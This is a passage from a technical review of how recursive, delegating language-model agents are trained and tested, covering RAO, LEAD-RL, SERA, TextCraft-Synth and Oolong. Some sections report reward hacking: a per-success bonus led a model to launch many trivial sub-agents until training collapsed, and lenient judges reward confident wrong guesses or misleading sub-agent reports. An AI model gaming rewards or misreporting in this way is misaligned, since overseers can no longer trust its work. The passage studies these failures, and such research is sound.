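Yang and colleagues trained two transformers from scratch, each with six layers and roughly 11 million weights. Both learned from the same expressions and correct calculations, but one received each calculation as a single text and the other received it frame by frame. The full texts in training were at most 595 tokens long, and within that limit both models were almost perfect on new expressions. The table gives their accuracy on longer ones.

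| Length of the full text, relative to the training limit | Recursive model (%) | Chain-of-thought model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1–1.25 | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25–1.5 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 1.5–2 | 99.6 | 14.2 |
| 2–2.5 | 98.6 | 10.6 |
| 2.5–3 | 95.7 | 6.2 |
| 3–5 | 92.4 | 10.1 |
| Over 5 | 76.4 | 9.7 |

Most answers are single digits, so the chain-of-thought model soon does no better than guessing.

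This collapse may be due mainly to how the networks represent position, rather than to shortcuts. Both networks learn a separate set of numbers for each position in a text. Training on texts of about 600 tokens leaves the numbers for position 1,000 untrained, so the chain-of-thought model's output there depends on meaningless values. The recursive model's position count restarts in each frame, so it mostly stays within the range covered in training. That is a real advantage of short contexts, but the gap might be smaller for the many large language models that represent position in ways that work better on longer texts.

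The recursive model also becomes less accurate on the longest calculations, partly because some of their frames are wider than any in training and so fall outside the guarantee. The widest training frame had 115 tokens. When Yang and colleagues left out expressions with wider frames, accuracy in the last row rose from 76.4% to 85.0%.

Accumulated errors probably don't explain all of the remaining 15%. The failure rate is 1.4% at 2 to 2.5 times the training limit, and a constant error rate per token would raise that to about 4% at six times the limit. Some of the narrower frames may be unfamiliar in other ways. The estimate is rough, though, because the last row seems to include only 72 expressions, of which the recursive model got 55 right.

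A separate experiment varied depth. Training expressions had at most ten levels of nested calls, counting the root, and the deepest test expressions had more than twice as many. The recursive model's accuracy stayed high, while the chain-of-thought model's fell steadily as depth increased. This experiment matches the inductive argument most closely, because the harder problems added levels but no frame was wider than the widest in training.

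### Six planted shortcuts

Yang and colleagues tested whether a chain-of-thought model learns shortcuts by building six training sets, each with a false clue that always matched the answer. The clue appeared in the full text but not in the recursive model's active frame. They then tested both models on expressions of the same form in which the clue no longer matched the answer.

In the first set, a sub-expression has some value *z*. The root raises *z* to the fourth power and adds another number, chosen in training so that the answer is *z* again. If *z* is 3, its fourth power is 81, which becomes 1, and the other number is 2. The correct answer is 3, and a model can get it by copying the 3 from earlier in the text. In the test, the other number might be 7, so the correct answer is 8, but copying still gives 3. The recursive model's root receives only the 1, which could also have come from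 1, 7 or 9, so it can't recover *z* without doing the addition.

Each row of the table covers 300 test expressions in which the clue was false.

| Planted clue | Recursive model correct (%) | Chain-of-thought correct (%) | Chain-of-thought answers that follow the clue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value returned deep in the calculation | 87.3 | 7.0 | 92.7 |
| A number inside an intermediate call | 86.0 | 0.3 | 99.3 |
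| The sum of the first three values returned in a sub-problem | 95.7 | 10.3 | 88.0 |
| The sum of the last three | 99.7 | 1.0 | 79.7 |
| The sum of the positions where a zero was returned | 97.0 | 14.7 | 69.7 |
| Whether the answer's position is even or odd | 99.7 | 9.7 | 90.3 |

While the clues still held, the chain-of-thought model scored at least 99.7% on every set, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. The question in the last row has only two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50%. The model scored 9.7%, which shows that it had thoroughly learned the wrong rule.

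These results are better evidence for the theory than the length test, because the false clues account for most of the wrong answers. In the first set, *z* has ten possible values and determines both numbers in the root's final addition, so training includes at most ten pairs of numbers for that addition. Most of the pairs in the test are new, but the recursive model still gets 87.3% right. It must have learned something about addition that goes beyond the frames it trained on, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

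However, the experiment was designed to favour isolation, since every clue lay outside the frame. Yang and colleagues left out variants in which the value passed to the root revealed the clue, because the recursive model could learn those shortcuts too. They also left out variants in which the root's frame lacked the information needed to determine the right answer. Isolation protects a model only from irrelevant text outside the frame, and it can also hide relevant text.

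### What an agent has to find for itself

Both Cai and colleagues and Yang and colleagues trained recursive networks on records in which every call was already in the right place. Their experiments show that a correct decomposition learned by imitation can transfer to much larger problems. In reinforcement learning of the kind Gandhi and colleagues use, the agent must instead find a decomposition by trial and error.

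The theory's central assumption is that the right answer to a sub-problem depends only on what is in its frame, and a wrong split undermines this. For example, when sub-agents double-count characters who cast a spell, context isolation makes the mistake harder to repair because no sub-agent has access to the others' counts.

Frames also vary much more in natural language. A calculator task has ten digits and a couple of dozen functions, so the same frames recur often. An agent's requests vary in wording and detail, so a sub-agent may never receive exactly the same one twice, and the formal guarantee hardly ever applies. Transfer then depends on the model treating similar requests alike. A large pretrained model may do this well, but that ability comes from its general training, not from isolation.

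Frames also don't always stay small as the problem grows. In the satisfiability puzzles from Yang and colleagues' earlier work, every call repeated the full puzzle, so on hard puzzles even the simplest call had to handle a longer list of conditions than any in training. This may be one reason the model did so much worse on hard puzzles than on medium ones. In the spell count, by contrast, the pieces can stay the same size as the problem grows.

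The inductive argument also holds only if the sub-problems are of the same kind as the original. The crafting game TextCraft-Synth meets this condition well. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments mostly used such tasks, and that many real tasks require different kinds of work, such as finding information, writing code and then debugging it. A model that can split a software project into those jobs still has to do each of them well, and practice on smaller projects may not teach it to.

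Lyu and colleagues treat splitting a task, solving the parts and evaluating the results as three linked abilities, and argue that each needs its own training signal. The theory of isolation mainly concerns solving the parts. It gives a reason to expect that a model that has learned to solve a sub-task will still solve it inside a larger tree of sub-tasks, but it doesn't explain how the model would learn to split a task correctly or recognise a bad answer.

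## How are models trained to delegate?

Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO) applies reinforcement learning to whole execution trees. The model attempts a task, launching sub-agents as it chooses, and the algorithm then scores every agent instance in the tree. All the instances share weights, so each update affects how the model splits tasks, solves them and combines the sub-agents' replies.

### The call that launches a sub-agent

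An RAO agent acts by writing Python code, and it delegates by calling a function named `launch_subagent`. In the crafting game, an agent that needs planks and rope might write:

```python
results = await asyncio.gather(
    launch_subagent({"plank": 4}, 20),
    launch_subagent({"rope": 2}, 15),
)
```

Each call specifies the items wanted and a budget of steps. `gather` runs the two sub-agents at the same time. If the rope required planks, the agent would make the calls one after the other. The sub-agents share their parent's inventory, so the parent can use the finished planks immediately. For *Oolong*, the call takes an instruction and a piece of the transcript, and the parent can specify any reply format that suits its code.

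Gandhi and colleagues limit each agent to 25 steps in the crafting game and in web research, and to 15 on *Oolong*. A tree of 40 crafting agents can therefore take up to 1,000 steps. During training, the recursion depth can reach six in the crafting game, four in web research and two on *Oolong*.

The prompts give the model part of the delegation strategy, so training mostly has to teach it to carry that strategy out well. The instructions for the crafting game strongly recommend delegating intermediate ingredients and add that sub-agents can delegate further. The instructions for *Oolong* suggest splitting the text into pieces of about 32,000 characters and forbid searching it by pattern matching.

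### A reward for every node

Each node in the tree receives a reward

*R* = *s* + *λ* · (average *s* of its immediate sub-agents),

where *s* is a node's success on its own task, from 0 to 1, and *λ* sets the size of a bonus for delegating well. Suppose *λ* is 0.4 and an agent fails its task, but two of its three sub-agents succeed at theirs. Its reward is 0 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 0.27. An agent that succeeds without any sub-agents gets 1, and one that succeeds along with all its sub-agents gets 1.4.

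Gandhi and colleagues used the bonus only on *Oolong*, to get delegation started. In the crafting game, the untrained model already delegated enough to solve some problems, so they set *λ* to zero. With *λ* at zero, delegating increases the parent's expected reward only if it makes the parent more likely to succeed.

The bonus depends on the success rate because a bonus for the number of successes made training unstable. With a bonus of 0.4 for each successful sub-agent, an agent that fails its task but launches ten sub-agents that succeed at trivial sub-tasks earns 4, while an agent that solves the task alone earns 1. When Gandhi and colleagues tried this bonus in the crafting game, the model learned to launch more and more sub-agents on easy, unnecessary sub-tasks. Each update took longer, and the success rate collapsed after about 40 updates. Training stayed stable with the rate bonus.

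The rate bonus still leaves a small incentive to delegate unnecessarily. An agent that could finish alone for a reward of 1 can get 1.4 by first launching one easy sub-agent, but launching nine more doesn't increase the reward further.

### Comparing sub-agents with root agents

The algorithm next turns each agent's reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the agent did than a baseline. Training makes an agent's actions more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. RAO builds eight trees for each task, and the baseline for every node in a tree is the average reward of the root agents in the other seven trees.

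Suppose *λ* is zero and three of those seven root agents succeeded, so the baseline is 3/7, or about 0.43. If this tree's root agent failed, its advantage is −0.43. A sub-agent in the same tree that did its own job correctly gets an advantage of +0.57. If every node had received the root agent's reward, the algorithm would have discouraged that sub-agent's good work.

It may seem unfair to compare sub-agents with root agents, whose tasks are usually harder. But the baseline doesn't change the average update. Suppose a sub-agent succeeds with probability 0.8, and training adjusts this probability directly. The update multiplies the advantage by the slope of the logarithm of the outcome's probability, which is 1/0.8 for a success and −1/0.2 for a failure. With a baseline *b*, the average update is

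0.8 × (1/0.8) × (1 − *b*) + 0.2 × (−1/0.2) × (0 − *b*) = (1 − *b*) + *b* = 1.

The baseline cancels out whatever its value, because probabilities always sum to one and so the slopes average to zero. The baseline must also be independent of what the sub-agent did, so it comes only from other trees.

A poor baseline can still make individual updates noisy. Averaging over several attempts at the same sub-task might give a better baseline, but the model generates different sub-tasks in each tree, so there are usually no repeated attempts to average.

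Gandhi and colleagues' proof covers only the baseline. Their stated objective is the average reward across all depths of the tree, which a parent could raise by setting easier sub-tasks. The update leaves out this effect because it weights each agent's actions by that agent's own reward, so it doesn't exactly follow the stated objective. This probably helps, since parents would otherwise get credit for the kind of trivial delegation that ruined the run with the count bonus.

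### Practice on easier problems

If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, eight attempts will all fail 43% of the time (0.9<sup>8</sup>). When that happens, ordinary reinforcement learning provides no training signal, because every attempt has the same reward. In RAO, the baseline is zero in this case, so any sub-agent that succeeded still gets an advantage of +1.

In the crafting game, for example, a sub-agent that has to make an ingredient has fewer layers of recipes to work through than its parent, so a failed attempt at a six-layer item can include several successful attempts at two-layer ones. The model in effect generates its own curriculum of easier practice problems related to the hard ones.

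Gandhi and colleagues credit this curriculum, along with the rewards for sub-agents, for the recursive agent's faster learning. But they measure speed in updates, and an update based on trees can include many more agent runs than one based on single attempts. The advantage also depends on the task. On the easier task of finding one relevant email, the recursive agent learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up.

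The curriculum adds problems easier than the originals but none harder, so any success on deeper problems has to come from transfer. It also works only if the agent delegates sensibly, because passing a whole task to a sub-agent creates no easier problem to practise on.

### Keeping the sub-agents from dominating

Trees can contain far more sub-agents than root agents. If every agent counted equally in a batch with 16 root agents and 240 depth-one sub-agents, 94% of the update would come from sub-agents. The root agents' work of splitting the original task and combining the results would have little influence.

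RAO therefore gives each agent at depth *d* the weight

*w*<sub>*d*</sub> = *N* / ((*D* + 1) · *N*<sub>*d*</sub>),

where *N* is the number of agents in the batch, *N*<sub>*d*</sub> is the number at that depth, and *D* is the greatest depth. Here each root agent gets 256/(2 × 16) = 8 and each sub-agent gets 256/(2 × 240) = 0.53. Both levels then have a total weight of 128.

The formula can also give a rare level too much influence. If one of the 240 sub-agents launched a sub-agent of its own, the new agent would have a weight of about 86, as much as all 240 combined.

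Gandhi and colleagues tested the weights and the separate rewards by training four versions of the model for 100 updates on medium-difficulty crafting problems.

| Success rate (%) | With depth weights | Without depth weights |
|---|---|---|
| Each node gets its own reward | 89 | 75 |
| Every node gets the root agent's reward | 79 | 61 |

The weights add 14 to 18 points and the separate rewards add 10 to 14. These differences are probably too large to be chance, because when Lyu and colleagues retrained RAO, its results had a standard deviation below four points across three runs at every level of difficulty. The effect of the weights suggests that practice on sub-tasks doesn't by itself teach a model to do the root agent's job. But the experiment used only medium problems, so it can't show whether either feature improves transfer to harder ones.

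### Who decides whether a sub-agent succeeded?

In the crafting game, a program checks whether a sub-agent made the requested items. This exact signal is one reason the game suits RAO well. On *Oolong* and in web research, Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge the sub-agents' work.

On *Oolong*, the judge reads the sub-agent's text and checks whether its answer is accurate. It also has instructions to fail any sub-agent that used pattern matching instead of reading the text or delegating it, even if the answer was right. The reward therefore trains the model to use a method the researchers chose in advance.

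Web research is harder to judge because the original questions have known answers, but the sub-tasks the model creates along the way do not. The judge has to decide whether a sub-agent's answer is correct and whether any further delegation was useful. It must reject work in which an agent delegated nearly its whole task without doing anything itself.

A judge that accepts some wrong answers could teach sub-agents to guess when they can't find the answer. Suppose an accepted answer gets a reward of 1 and the judge accepts one in five wrong answers. A sub-agent that admits it can't find the answer gets nothing, but a confident wrong guess gets 0.2 on average. The guess may mislead the root agent and lower its reward without lowering the sub-agent's. If there is also a delegation bonus, the parent gains by choosing sub-tasks whose answers the judge tends to accept. A judge that is too strict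 discourages correct but unusual ways of solving a sub-task.

### Training only the root agent

Other developers avoid judging sub-agents separately. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* describes a system that trains the root agent while its sub-agents run on frozen weights from an earlier stage of training. AsyncThink (Chi, Dong and colleagues, 2025, *The Era of Agentic Organization*) and Context-Folding (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*) train both roles but give them a common reward for the final result.

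| | RAO | Kimi K2.5 | AsyncThink | Context-Folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instances trained | Root agent and sub-agents | Root agent only | Root agent and sub-agents | Root agent and sub-agents |
| Greatest recursion depth in training | Six | One | One | One |
| Sub-agents run at the same time | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main reward | Each node's own success | Success on the whole task | Success on the whole task | Success on the whole task |
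| Additional rewards | Sometimes a bonus for sub-agents' success rate | Temporary bonuses for launching sub-agents and for sub-agents that finish | A capped bonus for working in parallel | Penalties for particular kinds of step |

Moonshot froze the sub-agents because whether the final answer is right doesn't show how well each sub-agent did. The algorithm can then treat their replies like search results and assign all the credit or blame to the root agent. However, the sub-agents don't improve, and the root agent learns to work with sub-agents that may differ from those it has later.

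Moonshot's model also tended to stop delegating and do everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. To prevent this, Moonshot adds a bonus to the reward for launching sub-agents. That bonus alone would invite the same abuse as RAO's count bonus, so a second bonus depends on the share of sub-agents that finish their tasks. Both bonuses shrink to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the final result. Moonshot also limits each run by its critical steps, the longest chain of dependent work, so extra sub-agents are useful only if they shorten that chain.

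The company also chose training tasks that are hard to finish one step at a time, such as searching many independent sources. The prompts don't tell the model to work in parallel, but the step limits favour it. Moonshot still uses this training method, according to Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, a help page for a product in which one agent can direct up to 300 others. *E³-Orch* (2026) also trains only the root agent, and its reward depends on cost and on whether the plans are complete.

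### Giving everyone the same reward

In AsyncThink, the root agent writes a "fork" tag to give a sub-agent a question and a "join" tag to collect the answer, and it can keep reasoning in between. Models have seen few examples of such exchanges, so Chi and colleagues first had GPT-4o write some and trained Qwen3-4B to imitate their format. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward that combines accuracy with a capped bonus for having several instances work at once. The cap limits how much the model can gain by running instances in parallel just to earn the bonus.

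Chi and colleagues tested each part of their training method on a number puzzle that asks for four different ways to reach a target by arithmetic. With the full method, the model found all four for 89.0% of puzzles. Without the bonus for parallel work, it did so for 85.3%, and the solutions took longer. After the imitation stage alone, it solved none, because it had learned the format but not how to use it. When they skipped imitation and went straight to reinforcement learning, the model reached only 64.8%. It launched sub-agents but never had more than one instance working at a time. Reinforcement learning can improve only on behaviour that the model already tries occasionally, so these systems need examples, bonuses or strongly worded prompts to get delegation started.

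Context-Folding differs more from the others. An agent opens a branch for a sub-task, works there, and returns a short message. The harness then removes the branch's steps from the main context. While in the branch, the agent can still read the main thread's history, so the branch isn't isolated from the main context. Branches run one at a time and can't open branches of their own.

Sun and colleagues found that a reward for the final result didn't teach this well. The agent did too much work in the main thread, and it often stayed in a branch after finishing the sub-task. They added penalties that apply to individual tokens:

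- −1 for work in the main thread once it fills more than half the context window, except for steps that open a branch
- −0.2 for everything in a branch that strays outside its sub-task, as judged by GPT-5-nano
- −1 for a failed tool call

The algorithm keeps the sum of reward and penalty between 0 and 1, so penalties have an effect only in successful runs. If half of the runs succeed, ordinary steps in a successful run get an advantage of +1, steps in a branch that strayed get +0.6, and excess work in the main thread gets −1. Every step in a failed run gets −1, whether or not it incurs a penalty.

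On a set of 150 web-research questions, the untrained model scored 42.0% with folding. Reinforcement learning without the penalties raised the score to 56.7%, and adding the penalties raised it to 62.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary reinforcement learning. The benefit of the penalties is less certain, because the 5.3 points they added amount to eight questions. On 500 software problems, the penalties added 1.6 points.

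### Newer ways to assign credit

Sharing one reward remains common. In *General learned delegation by clones* (2026), for instance, sub-agents receive the root agent's reward unless they break the required format. *From Delegation to Coordination* (November 2026) tests a compromise called LEAD-RL. Every instance starts with the team's advantage, and a judge labels each sub-agent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. The advantage can't be negative for a helpful report or positive for a harmful one. If the team's advantage is −0.8, a helpful sub-agent gets zero and the others get −0.8.

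Unlike RAO's judge for web research, this one has both the correct answer to the original question and the sub-agent's search results. When a search fails, it labels a cautious report neutral and a confident, misleading one harmful, which reduces the incentive to give misleading reports.

The experiment compared three kinds of reinforcement learning, all starting from the same model and using the same web-research questions.

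| Training | Accuracy (%) | Helpful reports (%) | Harmful reports (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.5 | 27.1 | 12.9 |
| Root agent only | 70.4 | 27.4 | 11.2 |
| Both roles, shared reward | 71.0 | 21.2 | 13.8 |
| Both roles, LEAD-RL | 73.5 | 31.5 | 9.9 |

Two of the three methods made the model less accurate. With a shared reward, the sub-agents' reports also got worse, which fits RAO's finding that each node should have its own reward. LEAD-RL did best, but it beat the starting model by only one point, which could be noise. Its reports also improved, but this is less impressive than it looks because the model was trained on the same kind of label used to measure the improvement. Speed was a clearer benefit, as the longest chain of steps fell from 403 to 244 on average.

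Lyu and colleagues build directly on RAO. They argue that its pass-or-fail scores don't separate good work from barely adequate work or show whether a sub-task was worth creating, and that judging every sub-agent takes a lot of compute. In their method, SERA, the parent writes a weighted list of success criteria before the sub-agent starts, and another instance of the same model later scores the work against that list. For example, a sub-agent that fully meets a criterion weighted 0.7 and half meets one weighted 0.3 gets 0.85. A sub-agent that doesn't complete its task gets zero.

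A model that writes its own grading criteria might make them too easy to meet. To prevent this, Lyu and colleagues run some sub-tasks several times from the same starting point and check the results with a program or an outside judge. They then train the model to write criteria that score the real successes above the failures.

SERA was compared with RAO in the crafting game and in TextWorld-Sync, a text game where agents must coordinate in a shared world.

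| Average success (%) | Crafting game | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|
| RAO | 68.9 | 51.9 |
| Criteria from the model, without training in writing them | 72.3 | 51.1 |
| Criteria from the model, with training in writing them | 74.8 | 60.3 |
| Full SERA, with a reward for splitting | 74.3 | 65.1 |

In TextWorld-Sync, training the model to write criteria accounts for most of the gain. SERA also needed about a quarter as many calls to the outside judge as RAO (36,000 versus 148,000). Lyu and colleagues used only one small model and two synthetic games, so it is unclear how well the method would work on tasks such as web research.

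The last row adds a reward for the decision to delegate. If a solved tree has ten agents without sub-agents, and four are in the branch that a delegation created, that delegation earns 0.4. Delegations in failed trees earn nothing. The added reward helped in TextWorld-Sync, where sub-tasks depend on one another, but not in the crafting game. An agent can exploit the formula by handing its entire task to one sub-agent, which earns the full reward of 1 because that branch then contains all the work.

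## Do trained delegators solve deeper problems than they were trained on?

Some of the first language models trained to call themselves on smaller problems learned school arithmetic. In *Recursion of Thought*, Lee and Kim (2023) taught a model to add 408 and 351 by solving 8 + 1 and then 40 + 35. The model writes a special token in place of each answer, which opens a new context where the same model solves the sub-problem. The answer then replaces the token. This process is much like the calls and returns in Yang and colleagues' recursive models.

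Because each context stayed short, a network with only 536,000 weights and a 2,048-token window could learn 32-digit multiplication, even though some problems took hundreds of thousands of tokens across all contexts. But these successes were on problem sizes used in training. A model trained on 8-digit multiplication failed at 16 digits, so short contexts alone didn't produce transfer to larger problems.

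Pasewark, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) had more success in *Re-Tuning*. They trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion weights on sums of up to 15 digits. To add 1234 and 5678, the model calls itself on 234 + 678, which leads to a call on 34 + 78, and so on. Accuracy stayed above 90% up to about 40 digits and was still near 50% at 60 digits, four times the training length. Models trained to write all the steps in one context solved no sum longer than 15 digits.

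The results on two other tasks were more modest. In one, the models had to choose numbers from a list so that their sum was as large as possible and no two were neighbours. After training on lists of up to five numbers, the models solved nearly 90% of lists of ten, but the smaller model solved only 40% of lists of fifteen. In the other, they had to tell whether a list of zeros and ones had an odd number of ones. Training used lists of up to 21 digits, and accuracy was still above 90% on lists of 40.

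On long sums, the models often copied the sub-problem incorrectly. The first call for a 60-digit sum contains two 59-digit numbers, far longer than any call in training. The mix of training problems also mattered. Most randomly chosen sums are long, so Pasewark and colleagues added extra short ones. The smaller model solved 69% of 50-digit sums when its training included the extra short ones, but none when it trained on the same number of examples without them.

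Both studies trained models to imitate correct splits written by a program, whereas Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO) uses reinforcement learning. RAO's sub-agents also supply the easier practice problems that Pasewark and colleagues had to add by hand.

### A game of invented recipes

Gandhi and colleagues built the crafting game TextCraft-Synth to make problems of any depth. They adapted it from TextCraft, replacing its Minecraft recipes with invented ones. The items have names such as `m5_i3`, so knowing Minecraft doesn't help. An agent starts with enough materials to make its target, and it can look up recipes, view its inventory and craft items.

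Here is a small example with more readable names. The target is one lantern, and the recipes are:

- 1 frame + 2 panes → 1 lantern
- 3 rods → 1 frame
- 1 ore → 2 rods
- 1 sand → 2 panes

Ore and sand are raw materials, with a crafting depth of zero. Rods and panes have depth one, the frame has depth two and the lantern has depth three. Each recipe makes a fixed amount, so making three rods requires using the rod recipe twice, which takes two ore and leaves one spare rod.

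A single agent makes the rods, the frame, the panes and the lantern in one context. A recursive agent can look up the lantern and launch two sub-agents at once, one for the frame and one for the panes. The frame sub-agent launches another for the rods and makes the frame when they are ready. The root agent then makes the lantern. The execution tree has a recursion depth of two, one less than the crafting depth, because the raw materials don't have to be made.

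Easy tasks have a crafting depth of two or three, medium tasks four to six, and hard tasks seven to nine. Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, on medium tasks only. They trained one version with sub-agents and one without.

### From six layers to nine

They ran the experiment twice, first with a context window of 8,000 tokens in both training and evaluation, then with 40,000 tokens in training and 256,000 in evaluation.

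| Success rate (%) | Single agent, 8K | Recursive agent, 8K | Single agent, 40K/256K | Recursive agent, 40K/256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (depth 2–3) | 55 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Medium (depth 4–6) | 17 | 96 | 87 | 98 |
| Hard (depth 7–9) | 0 | 88 | 20 | 88 |
| All | 24 | 95 | 73 | 96 |

The gap is widest with the small window, but that result is weaker evidence of transfer. The single agent solved only 17% of medium tasks, the kind it had trained on, so we would expect it to fail on hard ones. Its 8,000-token window can't hold a long history. The result shows that delegation can make up for a small window, but a larger window would help too.

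In the second setting, the evaluation window was large enough for every task. The single agent learned the game well, solving 87% of medium tasks, but its success rate fell by 67 points on hard ones, while the recursive agent's fell by only 10. Since neither agent was short of space, this is much better evidence that the recursive agent's training carries over to deeper problems.

The single agent still had to handle unfamiliar lengths of text. On the hard tasks that both systems solved, it processed an average of 34,000 tokens per step over 252 steps. If its history grew evenly, it ended at about 68,000 tokens, well beyond the 40,000-token window it had trained with. Gandhi and colleagues also stopped its training attempts at 200 steps, although they allowed 20,000 in evaluation. A typical successful run on a hard task was therefore longer than any run in training. The recursive agent avoided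 this problem because each instance had at most 25 steps.

This is one of the expected advantages of delegation, but a single agent trained on longer attempts might close some of the gap without any sub-agents.

### More steps, or less reliable ones?

Deeper tasks also take more steps, so some decline is expected even if an agent is just as reliable at each step. The table gives average steps and waiting times in the second setting for tasks that both systems solved.

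| | Steps, single agent | Steps, recursive agent | Seconds, single agent | Seconds, recursive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 11 | 21 | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| Medium | 60 | 109 | 38.1 | 20.9 |
| Hard | 252 | 694 | 180.0 | 73.3 |

From medium to hard tasks, the recursive agent's steps increase by a factor of 6.4. If its chance of a fatal error at each step stayed the same, its success rate would fall from 98% to

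0.98<sup>6.4</sup> ≈ 88%,

which is the rate that Gandhi and colleagues observed. The single agent's steps increase by a factor of 4.2, so the same calculation predicts a fall from 87% to 56%. It actually fell to 20%. The single agent seems to have become less reliable at each step, while the recursive agent did not.

This estimate is rough because the hard tasks that both systems solved are probably shorter than the other hard tasks. If so, length explains more of the single agent's decline, but the recursive agent also did even better than a constant error rate would predict.

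### Deeper recursion and shorter waits

The recursive agent also recursed deeper than it had in training. Gandhi and colleagues capped recursion depth at six during training and at twelve during evaluation. In successful runs, depth increased with task difficulty and exceeded six on hard tasks, reaching as high as ten.

They take the match between recursion depth and difficulty as a sign that the agent learned how much to delegate. The match could also arise if every agent followed a much simpler rule and handed each ingredient that needs crafting to a sub-agent. The execution tree would then copy the crafting tree, so items with deeper crafting trees would produce deeper recursion.

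That rule doesn't account for the deepest trees, though. A nine-layer item needs at most eight levels of sub-agents, so in a ten-level tree some agents probably passed an item to a sub-agent without breaking it down.

Delegation saved time on the larger tasks. The recursive agent was slightly slower on easy tasks, but 1.8 times as fast on medium ones and 2.5 times as fast on hard ones. It was faster on the hard tasks even though it took 2.8 times as many steps. The test machine had eight GPUs and worked on one task at a time, so concurrent sub-agents could use processors that a single agent would have left idle. The saving would probably be smaller on a busy server.

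### A second group's results

When Lyu and colleagues retrained RAO to compare it with SERA, they also trained only on medium tasks, and added a fourth level of even deeper tasks, called Extreme.

| Success rate (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, single agent | 79 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Untrained, with sub-agents | 74 | 27 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Trained single agent (better of two) | 95 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
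| RAO | 99 | 89 | 70 | 3 |
| SERA, without its reward for splitting | 98 | 96 | 80 | 12 |

The results on hard tasks show that RAO transfers to deeper problems, where sub-agents barely help an untrained model. But RAO's lead nearly disappears on Extreme tasks.

Tighter limits may be the main reason. Lyu and colleagues allowed only three levels of sub-agents, with 20 steps per agent and a context window of about 10,000 tokens. Suppose an item has ten layers and each delegation removes one. A sub-agent at the third level still has a seven-layer item to make and can't delegate further. Seven layers count as hard, and the trained single agents solved no hard tasks. But SERA solved 12% of Extreme tasks under the same limits, so the limits can't be the whole explanation. A fairer test of how far the strategy transfers would use items with more than nine layers and let the agents delegate at every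 layer.

Infini-AI-Lab's *TextCraft (Recursive Agent)* describes a third implementation, a version of RAO's design for the original Minecraft recipes. Training raised accuracy from about 41% to 80%, but the lab didn't test the model on deeper tasks than those in training, so the result adds little evidence on this question.

Much larger models working alone still find deeper tasks harder. In *Think Once, Act Fast*, Lai, Li and Liu (2026) tested current models on TextCraft-Synth without training them on the game. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved every task with a depth of two to four and 82% of those with a depth of five or six. Qwen3.8-27B also solved all the shallower tasks, but only 55% of the deeper ones. These scores aren't directly comparable with RAO's, because the agents used a different interface. They suggest that a strong model can solve many deep tasks without delegating, and it would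 be useful to know how much sub-agents would add.

### What the game makes easy

TextCraft-Synth suits delegation unusually well because its sub-tasks are smaller versions of the whole task, and each recipe lists them. For example, an agent that looks up the recipe for a lantern learns that it needs a frame and panes. In most real problems, someone has to work out what the sub-tasks are.

The look-up function also reports each item's crafting depth, so the agent can tell which ingredients are complicated enough to delegate. The instructions suggest giving a sub-agent eight to ten steps for each layer, and they include an example item of depth eight, which is deeper than any target in training.

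These hints don't explain the whole gap between the two trained systems, because the single agent could look up the same recipes and crafting depths, and only the advice about delegation was different. But the delegating model didn't have to discover divide-and-conquer, since it was told to use it and could see from the recipes where to split the task.

The model may also have practised parts of the hard tasks in training. Lai and colleagues built their tests from the published set of tasks and note that all their tasks share the same items and recipes. If the same is true of Gandhi and colleagues' tests, a nine-layer item can contain six-layer items that the model learned to make in training, so only the top few layers would be new. Making such an item would still be transfer to deeper problems, but easier than making deep items from entirely unfamiliar recipes.

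Finally, the agents have very little to combine, because finished items go straight into the shared inventory. The root agent can spot missing items by checking the inventory, whereas in the spell count a wrong reply looks just like a right one.

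## What do long-context aggregation benchmarks measure?

Problems in the crafting game get harder as the recipes get deeper. Questions about documents usually get harder as the text gets longer, but how much harder depends on the question. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a model has to find one fact, such as a password, in unrelated text. The answer depends on a single sentence, however much text surrounds it. In an aggregation task, such as counting all the spells in a transcript, the answer depends on facts throughout the text, so doubling the transcript's length roughly doubles the number of facts to find and combine.

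Zhang and colleagues classify tasks by whether this work stays constant as the input gets longer, grows linearly (in proportion to the length) or grows quadratically (in proportion to the square of the length).

| Growth | Example | Work for 1,000 lines | Work for 2,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Find the one line with a password | 1 relevant line | 1 relevant line |
| Linear | Put every line into a category | 1,000 decisions | 2,000 decisions |
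| Quadratic | Compare every line with every other | 499,500 comparisons | 1,999,000 comparisons |

Zhang and colleagues note that frontier models can reliably find a needle in more than a million tokens but struggle with *Oolong* at far shorter lengths. Results on one kind of task are therefore weak evidence about another. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) found in *You don't need long context* that frontier models lose little or no accuracy when the harness keeps their contexts short by regularly condensing the history. But they did not test *Oolong*, and some of their benchmarks need only a fixed amount of information. In one, the model has to recover 32 marked numbers whether the text has 4,000 tokens or 128,000. Another includes finding the most common words in a text, which depends on the whole text, but a short program can count words without a language model.

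### Counting categories that aren't in the text

Bertsch and colleagues built *Oolong* in two parts. *Oolong-synth* reuses ten collections of short texts that other researchers had already sorted into categories, such as spam and genuine messages. Each line of the input gives a date, a user number and one text:

```
Date: Jun 29, 2022 || User: 44436 || Instance: What does IOC stand for ?
```

This line comes from a collection of general-knowledge questions, which fall into six categories according to the answer they need, such as a location, a person or an abbreviation. The input lists the categories but doesn't say which one each line belongs to, so the model has to work out each line's category. It might then be asked "how many data points should be classified as label 'location'?" Other questions are about users (who has the most texts in a category) or time (whether a category was more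 common before or after some date). Models generally do worst on questions about time.

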